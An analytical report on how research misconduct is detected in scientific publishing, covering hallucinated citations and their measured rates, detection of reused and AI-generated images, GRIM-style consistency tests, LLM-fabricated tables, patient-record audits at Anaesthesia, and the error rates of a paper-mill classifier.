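Some authors carelessly paste a chatbot's answer into a manuscript along with text not meant for the paper, such as "Regenerate response", a button label in early versions of ChatGPT, or a sentence beginning "As an AI language model, I cannot". By January 2025 the Problematic Paper Screener had found more than 70 papers with such text. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* describes a similar search for phrases like "as of my last knowledge update".

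A sentence like this is good evidence that neither the authors nor the reviewers read the paper properly. It does not show that the research is false, and some publishers allow authors to use AI if they disclose it. Such sentences are also rare. Cabanac calls the 70 papers the tip of the tip of the iceberg, because anyone who reads the manuscript once before submitting can delete the sentence. Statistical detectors suggest that many more papers contain machine-written text.

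### How invented references get into papers

When a language model writes a reference without a search engine, it produces likely authors, a likely title and a likely journal, and the combination may not exist. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that in 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake.

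Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in the journal *Nature*, examine one such reference. Its three listed authors are real and have published together, and the first has worked on the supposed topic. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers are plausible. The DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. Naddaf and Quill also describe how Cabanac received an alert that a dental journal had cited one of his papers. The reference resembled the 2021 preprint on tortured phrases, but it named *Nature* as the journal and had a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. The dental journal corrected the reference in March 2026. One of the dental paper's authors said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions.

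Experts miss invented references too. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary (林, 2026). Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and checked all of them, but a journal editor still found one that did not exist. Reviewers mostly consider whether the cited work is relevant and whether anything important is missing, and an invented reference can look right on both counts. Retraction Watch reported a more extreme case, in which a Springer Nature journal published an article where 12 of the 14 references did not exist. A reader discovered this by searching for each one.

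### How many references are invented

The largest count is in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers that authors post without peer review).

The researchers compared each title with two large databases, which left 4.9% of the references unmatched. Many of these were websites, reports or titles that the software had read incorrectly. They used a language model to remove non-academic sources and clean up the titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and then searched for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references always remain unmatched after such a process, so the researchers did not call any individual reference invented. They used the unmatched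 rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess:

Estimated invented references = (current unmatched rate − baseline rate) × number of references

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The increase was mainly in papers where only a small share of the references failed to match, so a few authors submitting almost entirely fake reference lists could not have produced it.

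Topaz led the other large study, a letter to *The Lancet* that covered nearly 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz put the accuracy of the system that flagged the references at 91%, after independent reviewers checked its results. According to Practical Neurology, they checked references the system had flagged and did not estimate how many it missed.

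The *Lancet* team's count may have missed most invented references. In the last quarter of 2025, the team found 51 per 10,000 papers. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive in August works out to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many. A likely reason is that the *Lancet* team checked only references with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, and invented references often have no working identifier. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more real work that the databases do not cover. The *Lancet* count is therefore better evidence that particular papers contain invented references, but the larger estimate is probably closer to the true scale.

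Naddaf and Quill's figures also suggest that the *Lancet* rate is too low. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025, and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, found that the suspicious references in 22 were real, and could not settle the other 13. Even if no other publication in the sample had an invalid reference, the rate would be about 1.6%, or more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from that year.

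Conference papers in computer science have similar rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Naddaf and Quill put the rates at about 0.3% of papers in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, summarises the GhostCite study, which found invalid references in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025.

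Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. With access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions got past the moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85.3% of the invented references survived peer review and editing. When the *Lancet* team did its audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Topaz.

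### How to check a reference

A checking program first splits the reference into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier. If there is a DOI, the program looks it up in a registry such as Crossref and compares the registered details with the reference. Otherwise it searches for the title in databases such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, allowing for small differences in spelling. If that fails, a person can search the web and then the journal's archive. If the archive has a different article on the cited pages, the reference is wrong. If the title appears nowhere, the reference is probably fabricated.

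The last steps need a person because automated checks flag many real references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, began with 464 candidates and confirmed only 30 (6%) as invented. The researchers were cautious, so some of the others may also have been invented. Databases omit many regional journals and non-English works, so authors who cite them are more likely to have real references flagged.

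Programs also make the opposite mistake of accepting false references. In one reference from the computing education audit, the title and venue were real but every author was wrong, and a program that compared only titles would have accepted it. Google Scholar makes entries from other papers' reference lists, so a nonexistent work can acquire an entry once someone cites it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so their method misses invented references that other authors have copied. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that current tools cannot always identify highly realistic AI-generated references.

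### Why invented references are likely to become rarer

Research tools built on language models now usually search for papers before they write. Tay explains how this prevents invented references. The tool retrieves real papers from a database and gives each one a label. The model writes its answer using those labels, and ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved paper. The code also adds the full reference from the database, so the model doesn't have to write the authors or title itself. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking program. The program flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven referred to real works and had incomplete or inaccurate details.

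Chatbots have improved too. Queen and Zou gave recent models the prompts from the 2023 experiment and found that the models rarely invented references, although some still did. This is consistent with the rising counts in published papers. Topaz estimates that a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so the *Lancet* figures for early 2026 mostly describe papers submitted in 2025. If better models reduce the problem, the decline should first appear in papers published from late 2026 onwards. Both honest and dishonest authors can also check their reference lists with a free program before they submit.

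A harder problem will remain, because a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues think such citations are already more common than invented ones. The code that Tay describes can confirm that the model retrieved a paper, but not that the model described it correctly. To check that, someone has to read the cited paper or use newer software that compares claims with sources, which also makes mistakes.

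### What a trace proves

An invented reference proves that the authors did not check their reference list. It does not prove that they used AI, because Cabanac and colleagues found references to non-existent work in 2021, and Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a non-existent reference to papers from 2019 and 2021. It does not prove fraud either. In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the authors gave Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references and did not check the result. They probably meant to cite real papers.

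Other cases are harder to explain as carelessness. 李 and 梅 also describe a high school student's paper with invented references, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted after finding evidence of manipulated peer review. Topaz's team found 15 invented references in 11 papers that one journal published within a year. The papers covered several unrelated fields, yet the same two authors appeared on them repeatedly. Naddaf and Quill report two research ethicists' argument that inventing a source in a literature review amounts to inventing data if the review's conclusions depend on that source.

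A tortured phrase is stronger evidence of dishonesty. People who write in a second language make mistakes, but Besançon points out that they usually know the standard terms of their field. Several such phrases in one paper are good evidence that someone reworded copied text to hide its source. The measurements could still be real, but an editor would have good reason to ask for the underlying record.

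The absence of these traces is very weak evidence that a paper is honest. Suppose that 3% of papers are fabricated, that 5% of the fabricated ones contain a tortured phrase or an invented reference, and that no honest paper does. Finding a trace would then prove that a paper is fabricated, but finding none would lower the probability of fabrication only from 3% to about 2.9%. As language models improve, even fewer fabricated papers will contain these traces, so their absence will become even weaker evidence.

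## Signs of fabrication in images and data

Rewording a paper does not change its figures or numbers, and an author who has done no experiments has to copy or invent them. Some authors reuse a picture of a different experiment, and others make up averages that no real measurements could produce. Investigators have checks for both. How much generative AI weakens a check depends on whether the check looks for copying, inconsistency or a conflict with known facts.

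### How investigators find reused images

Many cases involve western blots, which show whether a sample contains a particular protein. Researchers separate the proteins by weight, transfer them to a membrane and use antibodies to make the target protein show up as a dark band. According to *GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), this often takes several days. One blot looks much like another, so a dishonest author can relabel an old image instead of running the experiment. Such an author can also pass off overlapping parts of one micrograph, a photograph taken through a microscope, as images from two different animals.

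A person can find reused images by comparing them in pairs and looking for the same specks, scratches or band edges. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) began this way in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. They were reviewing treatments for brain injury after a bleed around the brain, and became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals while doctors had no effective drug for patients. They looked at blots in 80 randomly chosen papers and immediately found reuse, but checking all 80 took two months. The full set of 608 papers contains 184,528 possible pairs of papers, too many to compare by eye.

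They therefore used Imagetwin, a commercial program that compares each figure with the rest of the paper and with a library of about 75 million published images. One common way to compare images is to find distinctive points in one, such as the corner of a band, describe the area around each point numerically, and look for the same descriptions in other images. A single match could be a coincidence, so one method covered in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* ignores pairs of images with three or fewer matching points.

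Aquarius and colleagues found problems in 243 of the 608 papers (40%), including image problems in 239. In 133 papers an image overlapped with one in a different paper, in 102 with another part of the same figure, and in 39 with another figure in the same paper. By July 2025 journals had retracted 19 of the 243 papers and corrected 55. Nine of the corrected papers still had problems.

Reused images are often honest mistakes. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of checks at the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 15 journals. Imagetwin scanned 2,627 accepted manuscripts. A specialist looked at whatever it flagged, then overlaid the two images in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other, which turns identical areas black. If the match held up, staff asked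 the authors to explain it and, where necessary, to send the original data.

ASM found duplicated images in 248 manuscripts. Most of the duplications were accidental, such as a placeholder picture that nobody had replaced, and the society withdrew its acceptance of only six manuscripts over image problems. About 5% of the duplications involved previously published images. But in the brain injury studies, more than half of the papers with image problems shared an image with another paper, which is harder to explain as a file mix-up.

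Chaturvedi and colleagues give ASM's duplication rate as 3.9% and conclude that duplication has not become more common since a 2016 study found 3.8%. But they calculated their rate from all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, of which they screened only 2,627. Among the screened manuscripts, the rate was 9.4%.

### Can people and software recognise generated images?

A newly generated image has no earlier copy, so a search for reuse will normally find nothing. Someone then has to recognise the fake from the picture alone.

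Experts cannot reliably identify AI-altered research images by eye. For *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make altered versions of 52 published images of blots and tumours, each reversing the original result. They showed all 104 images to 24 researchers with doctorates who regularly review manuscripts. The researchers' average accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake, and the same share of the authentic ones.

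The test included only successful forgeries, so it does not show how often a first attempt would fool anyone. Each fake also started from a published figure, so a search for reuse might still have matched the unchanged parts, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

Shao and colleagues built a blot generator so that others could test detection methods on its output. Two molecular biologists and a computer vision researcher who had served on misconduct inquiries examined 75 of its blots and failed to identify 81.3% as synthetic. They rejected at least 90% of the images from three other generators, so they were not accepting everything. The study does not report the experts' specificity, so it does not show how many real blots they would have called fake.

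Training helps a little. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) asked 816 students to judge whether 16 images of mouse kidney tissue were real or generated. Half were generated. Students who had studied tissue images were right 69.3% of the time, and the others 54.5%. Ten of the 526 trained students got all 16 right, more than would be expected by chance. Experienced pathologists might do better than students, but image generators have also improved since then.

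Software has mostly done no better. Shao and colleagues gave six general detectors 360 generated blots that they had checked for realism. Three detectors found none of them, and the best found 18.9%. It also flagged 29% to 34% of real blots, depending on the set, so it was more likely to flag a real blot than a fake one. Two methods designed for blots also failed. Imagetwin and Proofig, which publishers use, flagged none of a small set of examples.

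*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on diagrams and result figures, with 72,965 real images and 150,807 generated ones. None of nine existing detectors recognised more than about 15% of the generated figures. After training on such figures, the best detector averaged 95.6% accuracy. But when trained only on images from Google's generator, it recognised 97.6% of Google's images but 28.4% of OpenAI's. Slight compression of the files, which can easily happen to a figure on its way to publication, also reduced its accuracy to about 70%.

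A detector therefore needs retraining for each new generator, and its sensitivity may be very low until then. Even a perfect detector of generated images would not identify fabricated data.

False alarms are another problem, because generated blots are probably still a small minority. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three free detectors on 48 generated and 48 real blots. The most accurate, Is It AI?, flagged 95.8% of the generated blots but also 45.8% of the real ones. If one blot in ten were generated, 19% of its flags would be correct. If one in 200 were, 1% would be correct.

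Luo and colleagues tested the same detector in 2026 and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.73, compared with 0.90 in Gosselin's test. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The fakes in the 2026 test were newer but also of a different kind, so the drop cannot be attributed to better generators alone. The best of the three detectors in that test reached 0.79.

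### Checking reagents and biology against outside facts

A paper's claims can be wrong even when its images look convincing. Papers about genes often list nucleotide sequences, short strings of the letters A, C, G and T that stand for the building blocks of DNA. Researchers use molecules with these sequences to detect a gene or switch it off. Anyone can search for a sequence in public databases and see which gene it matches. If a paper lists a sequence as targeting one gene but it matches only another, the experiment cannot have worked as described. The same applies if a control sequence, which should not match any human gene, matches one.

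Invented sequences nearly always fail this check. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-letter sequences, but the human genome has only about 6 billion places where one could start, counting both strands of DNA. A random 20-letter sequence therefore has roughly a 0.5% chance of an exact match anywhere in the genome, and a much smaller chance of matching the right gene. Software can extract the sequences and run the searches, but a person still has to read the paper's claim about each one. Genuine sequences can also fail the check, because honest authors mistype letters and a sequence designed to match a gene's RNA copy may not appear unbroken in the genome.

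Cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow for years and share under a standard name, allow a similar check. Public registers list the species and tissue each line came from, and record lines that turned out to be something else. For example, researchers used a line called Chang Liver as liver cells, but it consists of HeLa cells, which came from a cervical cancer. A paper that presents it as normal liver is unsound, though its authors may have made an honest mistake. A cell line that appears in no register is more suspicious. A journal can ask where the cells came from and request a DNA profile to compare with known lines.

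Reviewers can also ask whether any experiment could have produced an image. Luo and colleagues recommend looking for biological errors, such as a band in the wrong place for the protein's weight or a tumour that grows impossibly fast. These checks make more sense than looking for smooth backgrounds and blurred edges, which can look artificial but, as Shao and colleagues point out, also occur in real blots.

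None of these checks depends on style, so better writing or more realistic images will not defeat them. But the databases are public and AI research tools can search them, so a fabricated paper can list the right sequences and a suitable cell line for an experiment that nobody performed.

### Impossible averages and the GRIM test

A reader can sometimes prove with simple arithmetic that a reported number is wrong. The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, checks whether an average is possible given the number of people who answered. Suppose 20 people each give a whole-number answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports an average of 3.47. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so the reported average must be wrong.

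With 20 people, the possible averages are 0.05 apart, so only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values can occur. Someone who makes up an average without considering this has an 80% chance of choosing an impossible one. The test weakens as the number of people increases, and with 100 or more it cannot rule out any two-decimal average.

A paper with genuine data can also fail this check. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 answers might add up to 66, for a mean that rounds to 3.47. An investigator has to find out how many people answered before drawing any conclusion.

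Related tests check other reported numbers. GRIMMER applies the same idea to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. SPRITE reconstructs sets of answers that would give the reported average and standard deviation, so an investigator can judge whether any are plausible. Statcheck recalculates p-values, the probabilities researchers use to judge whether chance could explain a result.

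In *Tools of the data detective*, Crone and Green (2025) review such tests and warn that an anomaly alone does not establish misconduct. Even a long list of anomalies may lead to few retractions. Brown and Heathers wrote a 50-page report on ten studies by the French psychologist Nicolas Guéguen. His university called for two retractions, but after four years only one paper had been retracted.

Other tests need the raw data. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* in many collections is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30% for 1 but less than 5% for 9. Invented figures may not follow this pattern, but neither do many real ones, such as adults' heights in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1. Crone and Green conclude that the law is of little use in psychology because it requires at least 250 numbers that span a wide range.

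GRIM and similar tests work because people who fabricate results often invent the summary statistics first. They make up a plausible mean, standard deviation and p-value without any data, and the three may contradict one another. Statistics calculated from a complete fake dataset are consistent with each other, so they pass these tests. AI makes such datasets easier to produce.

Investigators can still check whether the false data behave like real data. For example, people who score high on depression usually score high on anxiety too, and an invented dataset may lack that correlation. But this check relies on judging what is plausible, whereas GRIM can prove that a number is impossible.

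### Tables invented by language models

A language model that writes a whole paper in one go may never create a dataset, in which case the numbers in its tables come from the same word-by-word prediction as the text. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, tested whether software can detect this. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on language technology and had GPT-4o write 976 papers on similar topics with invented results. The papers contained 5,284 tables in total. Three doctoral students had difficulty spotting the fakes, with an AUC of 0.66 on 50 tables, half of them fake.

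The software splits each table into its wording (title, headings and row labels) and its digits. Another language model then calculates how predictable each part is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict:

Perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

The main signal is the perplexity of the digits minus the perplexity of the wording, where perplexity measures how hard the tokens (words, parts of words or digits) are to predict. Invented tables usually had conventional wording, but their digits were unusually hard to predict by comparison. The software also uses simpler features. Invented tables contained more repeated values, more columns that rose or fell neatly, and numbers with fewer decimal places. A statistical model combines these features into one score for the whole paper.

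The best version of the software found 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers with a false alarm rate of about 5%. At the same rate, it found only 21.8% of 197 papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. If 3% of submissions were fabricated, about one in three flagged papers would be fabricated if the fabricated papers resembled GPT-4o's, but only about one in nine if they resembled GPT-5.2's. Huang and colleagues recommend using the software to decide which papers a person should read first.

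The test also included no machine-written papers that report real experiments, a case that matters for AI-written research. All of its generated papers were fabricated, and all the papers it treated as genuine had human authors, so its results cannot show how the software would treat such a paper. The paper's numbers would come from measurements and should in principle look normal, but this would need to be tested.

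### What patient records showed at *Anaesthesia*

Journals can also ask for the data behind the tables. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, whose earlier work used only published summaries. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives, so before treatment the groups should differ only by chance in characteristics such as age and weight. Carlisle calculated how probable the reported differences were. Groups that are too different or too similar are suspicious.

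In 2012 he applied this to trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who turned out to have fabricated data in more than 160 papers. Schmidt, Bilotta and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* that 96 of 134 randomised studies by Fujii were inconsistent with chance, compared with 12 of 139 by other authors. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* reports that *Anaesthesia* decided in 2016 to screen every submitted trial with the method.

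Editors disagreed about how long a published test would stay useful. Retraction Watch (2017) quotes two who thought dishonest authors could quite easily produce data that would pass. The editor of *Anaesthesia* replied that plagiarism software is also freely available, yet the journal still caught plagiarised papers every week.

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, compared what he could find with and without individual patient records, which are spreadsheets with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. At first he requested records only when something looked suspicious. From spring 2019 the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries with many submissions, including China,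 Egypt, India and South Korea. In total he obtained records for 153 trials.

He searched the spreadsheets for copied blocks, repeated sequences, impossible values and odd patterns in the last digits, and he recalculated the published results. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that he thought a journal would have had to retract it.

| | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
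|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records available | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All trials | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Carlisle did not choose at random which authors to ask, so the first two rows are not a fair comparison and the 44% does not apply to trials in general. Comparing trials from the same country before and after the change of policy removes part of this problem. Carlisle found false data in 4 of 47 Chinese trials (9%) before the change and in 23 of 49 (47%) after it. For South Korea the figures were 2 of 61 (3%) and 5 of 26 (19%). Fraud is unlikely to have increased that much so quickly, so most of the rise probably came from seeing the records.

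His earlier test would have missed most of these cases, because the differences between the groups before treatment were unremarkable in 61 of the 73 trials with false data. An editor who requested records only when the summary data looked suspicious would not have seen the problem in those trials.

A trial could be labelled "false" without being fraudulent. The journal published two such trials after their authors corrected what seemed to be honest mistakes. Carlisle acknowledges that the categories reflect his own opinion, and that he judged authors more harshly if they had submitted a zombie trial before. Ioannidis (2020) notes in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* that nobody measured whether a second assessor would have agreed.

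But Carlisle also missed false data. He did not notice repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said an uncredited medical student had made up the data. He spent an average of three hours on each trial with records, and more than 24 hours on one the journal had already published. Rejection also failed to keep false data out of the literature, since 24 of the trials were later published, nearly all in other journals.

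Ioannidis argues that Carlisle caught only crude fabrication, such as large blocks of copied cells, and that a more skilful fabricator would have escaped. Generative AI makes this objection more serious, because a person filling thousands of cells by hand will be tempted to copy and paste, but software can fill each one separately. The gap between 2% and 44% therefore shows how much the records helped to expose fabrication done by hand, and there is no reason to expect the same gap when software generates them.

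### What each check compares

A check can compare a paper with itself, with other papers or with the world outside it. Generation affects each kind differently:

| Compared with | Examples | Effect of generation |
|---|---|---|
| The paper itself and its data | GRIM, repeated parts of a figure, copied rows in patient records | Large: one program can make the data and calculate consistent results from them |
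| Other papers | Image libraries, detectors trained on real and generated examples | Large for image libraries, since a new image has no match; detectors work until the generator changes |
| The world | Gene sequences, cell lines, protein weights, hospital records | Smaller: the facts stay the same, but a model can look up the public ones |

Within the last group, it matters who controls the facts. A fabricator can look up a gene sequence, but a hospital has its own appointment lists, consent forms and laboratory results to show whether 89 patients had operations there last spring. A fabricated spreadsheet can be internally consistent and still describe patients whom the hospital never treated.

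Checking this is slow and depends on other people's cooperation. Carlisle reports that the journal's editors spent many fruitless hours trying to reach ethics committees and regulators in other countries. Instruments that digitally sign their images, or logs of everything an AI system did, could provide similar evidence with less work, as long as the author cannot alter them.

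## Classifiers that flag whole literatures, and their error rates

A text classifier can scan millions of papers, too many for anyone to request the underlying records. It learns from labelled examples to sort documents into groups, so it can flag a paper that has no tortured phrase or duplicated image. In January 2026 Scancar and colleagues published the largest study of this kind in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Their classifier flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers, or 9.87%, as resembling the products of paper mills. Estimating how many came from mills requires the classifier's false-alarm rate, which the researchers could measure only on papers from a few countries and leading journals.

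### How the cancer classifier works

Scancar and colleagues suspected that mills use templates for titles and abstracts as well as for the rest of a paper. Titles and abstracts are also free to download, whereas many full papers are not. The researchers built the classifier in four steps:

1. They took 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database attributes to paper mills.
2. They chose an equal number of presumably genuine papers as controls. About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded mill retractions in cancer research. Another third came from four leading journals, *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*. The rest were 600 of the most cited Taiwanese cancer papers and 101 papers by Chinese authors in the same four journals. None had drawn concerns on PubPeer.
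3. They trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on 70% of the papers, used 17.5% to adjust its settings and kept 12.5% for testing. BERT can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they split each abstract into sentences and gave every sentence the same label as its paper.
4. For a new paper, the model estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper. The paper's score is the average of these probabilities, and the classifier flags the paper if the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms low.

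Labelling by sentence is crude, because an ordinary opening line about lung cancer counts as mill text if a mill used it. Averaging partly corrects this, since one such line cannot decide the result. But the researchers cannot see which features BERT relies on, so an author whose paper is flagged could not find out which words were responsible.

The researchers tested the classifier on the papers they had kept back and on a separate set. The mill papers in the separate set came from sleuths' lists of papers with signs of image manipulation.

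| Test | Mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | Controls left unflagged (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers kept back from training | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Sleuths' lists and new controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

The second sensitivity result is good evidence that the classifier learned more than the features of a few retracted batches, because other people had identified the papers in that test by looking at images. The specificity figures are harder to apply to the rest of the literature, since both control sets consist of the kinds of paper that the researchers thought least likely to come from a mill.

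### What a flag is worth at different base rates

With a sensitivity of 87%, the formula for positive predictive value gives the following results:

| Share of papers from mills | Flags that are right, at 96% specificity | Flags that are right, at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 64% |
| 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |

Scancar and colleagues assume a base rate of 10% and conclude that about 70% of flags would be correct. That assumption doesn't quite fit their own result. With a base rate of 10% and a specificity of 96%, the classifier would flag 12.3% of all papers (8.7% correctly and 3.6% wrongly), but it actually flagged 9.87%.

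It makes more sense to start from the share flagged and work back to the base rate. If the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity, then:

Estimated share from mills = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If specificity is 96%, the estimated share of mill papers is (0.0987 − 0.04) / (0.87 − 0.04), or about 7% of cancer papers, and about 62% of the flags are right. If specificity is 99%, the estimate is about 10%, and 91% of the flags are right. Raising specificity by three percentage points therefore increases the estimated number of mill papers from about 187,000 to 273,000.

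Both estimates are well above the 3% that Scancar and colleagues cite for biology and medicine as a whole. According to Chemistry World, Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies makes a competing tool, earlier found that 1% of all papers in the PubMed database resembled mill papers. Cancer research may well be worse affected than other fields, because experiments on genes and cell lines are easy to fake and the pressure to publish is great. But these figures come from different methods, so they don't show how much worse.

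Using one false-alarm rate for every country is a mistake. The classifier flagged 10,511 papers from the United States, 2% of that country's cancer papers. That total includes correct flags as well as false ones, so the false-alarm rate for American papers can hardly be above 2%, half the rate the first test suggests. The classifier flagged much larger shares of papers from China (36%), Iran (20%), Saudi Arabia (16%) and Egypt (15%), and a low false-alarm rate in the United States is not evidence of a low rate in those countries.

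### Is the classifier biased against Chinese authors?

The classifier flagged 177,907 of 497,672 Chinese cancer papers. If its sensitivity for these papers is also 87%, the same flagged share could come from very different mixtures of fraud and false alarms:

| Share of Chinese papers from mills | Share of genuine Chinese papers flagged |
|---|---|
| 41% | 0% |
| 32% | 12% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 30% |

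Choosing between these rows requires a large sample of ordinary Chinese papers known to be genuine, which the study lacked. The mill papers in its training set came mostly from China, while its Chinese controls all came from four journals that accept few papers and edit them carefully. A classifier could separate the two groups partly by the English of authors writing in a second language, or by the routine style of a modest study. Mill papers also often concern microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, so an honest paper on microRNAs might score higher for its subject alone.

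Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they chose the controls to avoid undetected mill papers. They included the Taiwanese papers because most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin but the country has almost no mill retractions. This precaution is sensible, but the 600 papers were among Taiwan's most cited, so they may be better written than a typical paper from either Taiwan or China.

The researchers note that the classifier wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls across both tests, too few for them to find a pattern. The totals suggest, however, that it flagged Taiwanese and Chinese controls more often than others. The first test included Taiwanese controls, and the second apparently did not. If Nordic controls and those from leading journals were flagged as rarely in the first test as in the second, they would account for only about two of the first test's 12 false alarms.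 The other ten or so would come from about 88 Taiwanese and Chinese controls, a false-alarm rate of around 12%. This estimate is indirect and based on small numbers, but it is far above the overall rate of about 1%.

If the false-positive rate were 12%, mills would still have produced about 32% of Chinese cancer papers, so false positives would not account for the main result. The classifier would also have flagged about 40,000 genuine Chinese papers. If it wrongly flags ordinary papers more often than highly cited ones, that number would be higher and the estimate for mills lower.

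Scancar and colleagues also argue that a classifier biased against Chinese authors would not miss so many of their mill papers. Chinese authors wrote 90% of the mill papers that the classifier missed, but only 47% of all the papers in the tests.

The 90% Chinese share of missed mill papers should be compared with the Chinese share of all mill papers, not with the 47% share of all test papers. The 47% is much lower because half of the test papers were controls, few of them Chinese. If 5% of the controls were Chinese, as in the training set, then about 89% of the mill papers would be Chinese, and the classifier would have missed them about as often as other mill papers. This doesn't settle whether the classifier is biased, because bias would show up among genuine Chinese papers.

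The classifier has stronger support from evidence that doesn't depend on wording. Scancar and colleagues ran it on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong gene sequences or doubtful cell lines. It flagged 72% of them, twice the rate for Chinese papers in general, although it had no information about those errors. Part of the difference may come from subject matter, since the 873 papers concern laboratory research on genes and cells, a field where the classifier flags many papers anyway. Comparing them with papers on the same genes that list correct sequences would show how much of the difference subject matter explains.

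The later study of citations, which Rediff reported, used the same classifier. *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍* (许悦, 2026) reports that the classifier flagged 12.3% of the papers studied, which came from 20 high-impact journals on the molecular biology of cancer. *Nature Cancer* was the only journal with no flagged papers. Day objected that nobody knew how false alarms had affected the results. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on both studies, replied that some flagged papers may be genuine but the sample was large enough for the overall trend to hold.

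Barnett is right about random false alarms, because they would make flagged and unflagged papers look more alike, so the real difference in citations would be larger than the measured one. But a large sample doesn't help if the errors follow a pattern. Researchers in one country who work on similar genes may cite one another for ordinary reasons, and a classifier that responds to their topic or style would flag their papers together. Such errors don't explain as easily why the flagged papers had more citations but fewer readers.

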